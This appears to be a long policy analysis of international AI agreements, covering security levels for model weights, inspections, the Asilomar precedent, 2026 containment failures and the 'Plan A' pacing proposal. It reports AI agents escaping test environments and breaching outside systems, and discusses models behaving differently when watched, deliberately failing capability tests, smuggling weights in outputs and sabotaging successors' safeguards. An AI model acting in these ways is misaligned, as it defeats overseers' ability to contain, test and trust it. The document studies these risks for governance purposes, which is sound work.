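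| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
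| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Layers of security help a great deal if they fail independently. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting past any one layer has a 9% chance against two, 0.8% against four and less than 0.01% against eight. But a bribed administrator might be able to bypass all of them. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding such a person, the risk stays above 1% however many layers the developer adds.

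Output limits work because model weights are so large. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to send out two terabytes. The same connection could carry roughly 17,000 words of English a second, plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would cripple legitimate use. A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on the model's outputs, meant to make this kind of theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

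### How near developers are

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, put frontier companies at roughly SL3. This is one writer's estimate, and the companies do not publish their levels. The essay credits Anthropic with some steps towards SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data, though the data limit is enforced in the network and not yet in hardware.

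Anthropic's third-level security standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not attacks that a state designs specifically for Anthropic, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company expected to need a higher standard for those, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) set targets in September for experimental projects against the best-resourced attackers. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the most likely thief of each developer's weights would be one of the world's strongest cyber powers, so SL3 would be too low.

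According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since RAND says state hackers often go undetected for years. RAND also counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. In both cases the developer had first shared the model with outsiders.

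The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written for a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the laboratories. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to \$1 billion. The draft calls for disconnecting the whole research network from the internet. Within that network, the weights would stay in smaller enclaves, each in a single building, and any large transfer between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives.

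Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also note that makers of today's AI chips do not claim the chips resist physical attack, and that better ones take years to develop. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the White House to coordinate work on these problems over two to three years.

A treaty that demanded SL5 in 2026 would cap capabilities for at least a couple of years, because nobody could meet the condition. But developers would have a much better idea of how to meet it than of how to prove alignment. RAND left out measures that need novel research, so most of the remaining work is engineering, construction and hiring.

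### What an inspector could check

| What inspectors examine | What they could establish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Its walls, guards, shielding and number of chips | A second site that the state has not declared |
| Access rules | Who can reach the weights, and whether two people must approve | Whether those two people take orders from the same intelligence agency |
| Network links | Which cables leave the building and how much data they can carry | Flaws in the equipment that only its maker or a spy agency knows about |
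| Copies of the weights | The declared copies, and their movements since monitoring began | A copy that somebody made earlier |
| Staff vetting | The procedure, and whether the developer follows it | Whom the staff would obey under pressure |

Copies of the weights are the hardest thing to rule out. Missing plutonium shows up in a plant's accounts, but copying weights leaves the original unchanged, and two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone. Monitoring would therefore have to start before training. Inspectors could examine the building while it was empty, install cameras, and then monitor only what entered or left.

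Arms control has a precedent for monitoring what leaves a facility. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, checking outgoing loads big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to show the other how it built missiles. The method suits AI less well because model weights can be carried out on a small storage device.

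Scher and Thiergart suggest a barrier that inspectors could check without seeing any code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could run a model that answers in text, but the groups could not efficiently work together on a large training run. The slow links would also hinder anyone trying to take the weights out.

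Inspectors would also need an agreed procedure. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Developing protocols for auditing AI companies' security ranked seventh in importance. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells such audits, a conflict of interest they disclose.

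### Every inspector is another person with access

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. If 30 employees have access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is about 3%. Adding 20 inspectors from a rival state, each with a 5% chance of being a successful spy, raises that risk to about 65%.

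Although the figures are invented, unauthorised access is a real danger. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. The group was able to use the model, but nobody has reported that it took the weights.

Keeping inspectors away from the weights would remove most, but not all, of this risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) warns that the ideas behind a model can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, so an inspector could learn something valuable without touching a computer. Inspectors could stay outside the building, but they could then check much less of what is in the table above.

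Secrecy about the security measures would also be a problem at SL5, the highest security level. If American intelligence agencies helped a laboratory reach that level, they would hardly let Chinese inspectors study their methods, so Beijing might have to take Washington's word that the site was secure. A false claim of security would at least harm Beijing less than a false claim of alignment, because poor security usually hurts the developer first.

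### The precedent in biology

Biologists once resumed risky research under containment before anyone had shown it was safe. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain kinds of recombinant DNA work.

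In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. They also agreed that a few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on the agreement. The guidelines divided laboratories into four classes, from P1, which required little more than good ordinary practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks.

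The guidelines also required a barrier that did not depend on the building. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use bacteria weakened so that no more than one in 100 million would maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a one-millilitre spill could leave up to about ten that still carried the DNA.

Evidence of safety came later, much of it from experiments done under containment. In the late 1970s researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a P4 laboratory and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. From 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

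This worked for several reasons. Scientists could run the dangerous experiment on a small scale to find out whether their fears were justified. The NIH could cut off a laboratory's funding. Researchers competed for papers and patents, which made some careless, but no country's survival was at stake. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again.

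It also helped that the hazard turned out to be small, so the barriers were never tested as their designers had expected. Barriers around germs known to be deadly have a worse record. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in their laboratories in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended.

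An AI treaty could also match precautions to risk. RAND's levels describe only which attackers a site can resist, so negotiators would still have to decide which models need which level. AI also has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, since stolen weights work on any suitable computer. The closest thing would be weights that run only inside tamper-proof hardware, which Gekker and colleagues list among the things still to be built.

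The biggest difference between containing bacteria and containing AI is what researchers can learn during containment. Bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but a model may notice that it is in a sealed laboratory, so years of good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how it would behave outside. Containment was temporary for biologists because it let them collect the evidence that justified lifting it. For AI, it might have to last until somebody found a way to examine a model's aims directly.

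The NIH's guidelines also did nothing to restrain a hostile state. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme used genetic engineering throughout this period.

### How well barriers held in 2026

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well barriers contain AI models. OpenAI's agents reached Medicare, Hugging Face and a public chatbot. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of one of the UK AI Security Institute's test environments. It did not go on to try other companies' websites.

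The British case matters most for a treaty because governments would ask a body like the institute to do the testing. An inspectorate that runs a rival's model in its own test environment must also contain it, and may do so less well than the developer.

Detection was also slow. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it took far longer to find the Medicare break-in. Under a containment condition, inspectors would need to know that the developer can notice an escape within minutes. They could test this by staging unannounced escapes.

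These failures do not show that strong barriers would fail. They happened in test and training environments that were probably far below SL4, at least some of which had setup mistakes. A network with no outside connection would probably have stopped most of them. None of the accounts describes a model copying its own weights out. Still, the barriers failed at two of the richest developers and at a government institute, and people make mistakes in sealed buildings too. Companies would also face constant pressure to reconnect their models, because models are much more useful with internet access.

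Sealing up the best models also hurts defenders. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports a software executive's remark that Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents with open models because it could not get access to frontier ones.

### Harm that never crosses the barrier

Containment is meant to prevent theft and escape. It does much less to stop a model from doing harm during its authorised work, or an owner from using the model to do harm.

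Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a laboratory to gain more from using its models internally than from selling them. A misaligned model there could do harm without escaping, by weakening its successor's safeguards or hiding flaws in software that the company then released. Output limits would not prevent this, because a harmful program may be only a few kilobytes long and could leave in a fraction of a second at a rate that would make stealing the weights take 231 days. The draft standard counts misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, and many of its defences against spies would also hinder them, but it does not yet include any measures specific to them.

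Security measures even more clearly fail to protect against the owner's own plans for the model. A government whose sealed model can find security holes has a weapon, and the seal makes it harder for a rival to see what the model is doing. Chinese officials worried about American cyberattacks would not be reassured to hear that the model used in them was well guarded.

Securing a model's weights also doesn't protect its abilities once customers can use it. Companies can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, through millions of requests, since at least late 2024. The accusation comes from a rival country's security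 agencies, but the technique is well known and doesn't require stealing weights. A sealed model with no outside customers would be much less exposed to distillation.

The value of containment therefore depends on how much of the harm would come from authorised use. Suppose again that a model has a 90% chance of being safe and would do harm of 20 if it is not, and that sealed use brings only 30% of the benefit of full release. The expected benefit is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and without barriers the expected harm is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. If a share $a$ of that harm would come from authorised use, perfect barriers leave a value of $0.27 - 2a$, which is better than a ban only if $a$ is below 13.5%. If $a$ is 5%, the barriers would have to stop about 91% of the remaining harm for containment to be better than a ban.

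A treaty could reduce $a$ by limiting what the model may do inside the facility. It might allow research on materials or medicines and forbid cyber operations and work on more capable models. But inspectors would then have to read the logs of the model's work, which are among the things a developer least wants a rival to see.

### Barriers that rivals cannot break

Some strategists prefer that rival projects stay easy to break into. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because its rivals could sabotage any project that threatened to dominate them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher point out that this requires security strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for other states to see a project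 and disable it.

In RAND's terms, SL3 roughly fits that description and SL5 does not. The SL5 draft aims to protect a model's availability as well as its secrecy, so a laboratory that met it would be hard to sabotage as well as to steal from. A treaty that required SL5 for a permit would take away each government's main means of stopping the other if the treaty broke down.

The construction period could be the most dangerous. If Chinese officials believed that an American laboratory would be out of reach in 18 months, they would have a reason to act before then. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with a similar fear by limiting missile defences, so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear exchange unharmed.

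Negotiators could partly separate protection against theft from protection against shutdown, because even a large data centre that is hard to steal from depends on power lines and cooling equipment that nobody can hide. The treaty could leave these exposed, or give each government a switch that cuts the power. But the switch would be a target for hackers, and a government might use it to win a trade dispute. Cutting the power would not destroy the weights, so the owner could start again wherever it had a copy and enough chips.

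Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, think the risk of war would be high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. They also doubt that such a world would stay stable, since it depends on rivals being able to see into each other's projects. If they are right, losing the ability to sabotage a rival may be acceptable once inspectors can provide the same visibility. Inspections would then have to start at both countries' sites before either government finished hardening them, while the sites were still at SL3 and easiest to spy on.

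## Could a slow, openly monitored pace replace a safety test?

One plan deliberately leaves data centres open to sabotage to deter both sides from breaking an agreement on how fast AI may improve. Because a limit on pace applies to every developer, governments could slow them all down without first deciding whose models are safe.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year story about a policy called Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody acted, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. The American government makes wise choices by assumption, while other countries cheat when it benefits them. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the premise as a belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the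 world is ready.

### The deal, step by step

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a scenario he helped write. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that it can't control AI while racing China. AI dominates the 2028 election, and the next president offers China a deal. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

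Inspectors start by finding the chips. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5%, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records lead to many of the rest. Both countries then move their chips to licensed sites that the other can inspect. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop, cost a few billion dollars at first, and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

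The figure of 98.5% of chips accounted for may be optimistic. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 5% might be missing. The project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If progress were proportional to chips, a programme with 5% would need about a third of that time. No single government is likely to hold all the missing chips, but the safety margin depends heavily on how many are missing, which nobody knows well.

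The central rule bans intelligence explosions, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems that then do the research faster. In the scenario, if there is no deal, superintelligence arrives only about two months after AI that outperforms top human experts. With a deal, companies keep training models in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Capabilities stop rising in the mid-2030s at the level of top experts and stay there for several years.

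Companies also have to publish how they train frontier models, including the architecture, training methods and alignment techniques, which the paper calls total research transparency. Customers' conversations and the weights stay private. Publication makes a better algorithm much less valuable to the company that finds it, because competitors can copy it. It also lets companies in several countries catch up, which the paper supports as a way to keep a few executives or one president from controlling the most powerful AI.

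Finally, each country builds its new data centres where the other could destroy them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's new data centres, and both go back to roughly the computing power they had before. The proposal calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

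The permitted pace is still very fast. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI chips grows about fivefold ($10^{0.7}$) each year from 2030 to 2033. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, or more than 3,000-fold over the three years. Plan A therefore restricts which algorithms companies may use, so that most of the improvement comes from chips, which inspectors can count. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend.

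### Where someone still has to judge

Alexander says the agreement aims to go "as fast as possible without compromising on safety", so somebody has to decide when going faster would compromise safety.

| Stage in the scenario | What officials can count | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2029, the deal begins | Chips, data centres, training runs | Very little |
| Early 2030s, the ceiling rises | Chips and operations | Whether models are ready for a higher ceiling, and which algorithms are too dangerous to use |
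| Mid-2030s, development pauses at top-expert level | Copies of weights, network links | Whether the barriers around the models would hold |
| Late 2030s, AI systems work on alignment | How much computing the research uses | Whether the research is honest and correct |
| About 2040, AI systems take over some government powers | Nothing that settles the question | Whether the systems are fully aligned |

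A pace limit requires no safety judgement in the first of these stages, but it does in the later ones. Because the ceiling limits capability, officials also need capability tests, which a developer could have its model fail on purpose. Member countries would decide together which published algorithms were too dangerous to use, and each would regulate its own companies.

At the expert level, the plan relies mainly on control. Data centre connections would be so slow that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did. Researchers would deliberately build misaligned models under strict conditions to see whether a hostile model could escape.

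The last judgement is a full safety condition. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over powers such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making policy. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. As in MIRI's draft, the limits stay by default, so two governments that couldn't agree would still have a capability cap.

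Countries would give up far less under that cap than under one at today's level, because AI systems as capable as top experts would already provide cheap research, medical care and engineering. Governments would have much less reason to break the deal over a disputed safety case, though a rival's misuse of its expert-level models would remain a serious threat.

### What openness would change

Secrecy about training methods is one of the main obstacles to checking a rival's model, and publication would remove it. Under Plan A the methods are already public, so inspectors from Beijing would learn little new. But the United States would lose much of its lead by publishing them.

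Outside scientists could also find flaws that a company had missed or ignored. If each of ten independent groups has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. This gain disappears if the model can fool every test the groups know. Openness makes self-reports much easier to check, but it doesn't establish what evidence of alignment would be enough.

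The policy's openness can also speed up AI development. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that AI has advanced largely because researchers published their discoveries, as in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, where inspectors in large data centres would never see it run. The commenter wanted to penalise sharing such research and, ideally, to close the laboratories.

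Someone who helped write the plan replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. These are good replies, but they don't remove the danger. The plan is safest if most algorithmic progress needs huge amounts of compute to be useful. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of it does.

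### Chips are easier to count than mistakes

A government could obey every rule on chips and still approve an unsafe model. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, reports that the plan's supporting material acknowledges this risk and considers what happens if officials approve flawed safety cases. Inspectors can check that a training run used a permitted number of operations, but the officials who read the safety case may want it to succeed, because a higher limit on operations means more growth.

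A slower pace helps with problems that take time to appear. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. They would have no time for this at full speed but would have years under Plan A. He accepts, however, that extra years would not by themselves expose a model that was hiding its aims.

He answers that the time would go into research. He doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, but believes a billion honest expert-level AI systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. The difficulty is finding out whether they are honest. The plan is to start by getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts, and use it to build more trustworthy models.

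People would struggle to check so much work. Alexander imagines tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment research. If 100,000 people spent ten years reviewing the results, each reviewer would have to cover at least 10,000 years of research every year. They would have to rely on other AI systems for nearly all of it, or on proofs that a simple program could check. The authors hope a new, more mathematical kind of AI will make such proofs possible.

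Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic whom thezvi quotes, doubts that more time would help much. He asks what researchers could have learned during a pause in 2023 that would have made Anthropic's Mythos safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that the plan scales quickly to expert-level models and pauses there, not at today's level, so that researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. This addresses Tabarrok's example, but it means taking the risk of building expert-level models first.

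Kokotajlo estimates that the risk of total catastrophe is about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and that the chance of AI systems escaping human control under present conditions is above 50%. Someone who accepts both estimates should strongly favor the plan, but someone who puts the present risk at 5% should reject it.

### Why not stop altogether?

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects it to fail. He thinks people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, and would continue when the honest conclusion was to back off. He sees the plan's main value as a chance to produce evidence that frightens leaders into a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S.

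The authors are sympathetic to a shutdown, and one wrote in the discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A". They don't recommend it because they expect it to collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. Secret projects would also get easier to run every year, and other dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would remain in the meantime.

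The case for Plan A over a shutdown depends on how long an agreement would last and how long alignment would take. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 40% chance of lasting 30. If AI systems could solve alignment in ten years, Plan A would have a large advantage over a shutdown that needed 30 years of human research. If the AI systems' solutions would be wrong, as Soares expects, Plan A would end in disaster even if the agreement held, and the shutdown would be the better choice despite its 40% chance of lasting long enough.

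A shutdown would also leave less to fight over if it collapsed, because nobody would have spent the intervening years building data centres.

### If the deal breaks down midway

Tom Davidson's main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is that Plan A holds software back just short of an intelligence explosion while the world keeps adding chips. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

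He uses the project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of $C$, the explosion is therefore $5^{\log_{10} C}$ times as fast. The table applies this formula to an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | How much faster the explosion is | How long it lasts |
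|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The estimate is rough, and an explosion might hit other limits first, such as the time experiments take. But even if the last figure is too low by a factor of ten, governments would have less than a week to respond. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms banned by the agreement, and anyone who cheated could use all of them at once. The more powerful the idle software and hardware, the more reason each government has to fear that the other will move first.

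Compute destruction is the proposed answer to this problem, but Davidson raises three doubts about it. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheating government might defend its data centres or disable the shutdown mechanism in advance. The other government might choose not to act.

The third worries him most. In nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Under Plan A, a government that destroyed a cheat's data centres would lose its own, so fear of retaliation would discourage it from punishing the violation. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

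China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If both destroyed their new data centres, they would fall back on chips in storage, of which the United States has 80% and China 8%. China's compute would drop from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could severely damage two economies within hours. He also proposes freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, the opposite of Plan A's approach. A collapse of the agreement would then be less explosive. Governments could also switch to adding chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade anyone to demolish existing data centres.

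The drawback is that software is harder to monitor. New algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and software progress may lead to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. Inspectors would lose much of the advantage of being able to count chips. Davidson says he is unsure which approach is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which accuses Krier, a Google DeepMind policy specialist, of misrepresentation, describes Davidson's criticism as constructive.

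If the agreement collapsed in the 2030s, the result could be less dangerous than a race today if researchers had learned a great deal about alignment in the meantime, but a faster intelligence explosion would leave less time to use that knowledge. The agreement would help most if it lasted until the research was finished, and it could do real harm if it ended shortly before then.

### What governments would have to do

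Plan A would require more than any government has agreed to. The United States and China would need to control chip sales, admit each other's inspectors, force companies to publish their most valuable secrets, and build critical infrastructure within reach of a rival's weapons. Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at 5% to 20%.

thezvi collects several reasons to expect less. One critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres. Another thinks China would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that locked in American superiority, and American negotiators might insist on exactly that. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that the controls violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy and are a recipe for authoritarianism. The authors' defence is that publication and the spread of AI among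 many companies would make power harder to concentrate, but a government would still have to run the inspections.

Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he would oppose the plan if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards it if he expected superintelligence in 2030. He suggests that both camps should agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. His proposal resembles the if-then promises behind the Conditional Treaty. thezvi likes Buterin's proposal but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because the AI industry has already crossed several former red lines.

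Calls for pacing from inside the industry are much simpler. Employees made one in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

Companies can embed evaluators without government action. Coordinating a slower pace is harder because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Governments would have to exempt such an agreement or set the pace themselves. Global cooperation would also require a way to check that Chinese companies were slowing down, which would involve most of the inspections in Plan A. The employees can't set their companies' pace, so their appeal also depends on their employers agreeing or on a law that binds all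 the companies.

Governments may be too slow for any of these measures. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. A pace limit would give governments more time to act, but they would have to impose it quickly.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is consistent with his view, since catching up is easier than leading. But once it caught up, that company could go ahead alone.

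One of his suggestions for a first step is to make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. A company that now uses 60% for research would have to cut its research compute by two-thirds, but if its total compute tripled the following year, it could do as much research as before. To slow research for longer, a government would have to keep lowering the research share or limit total compute.
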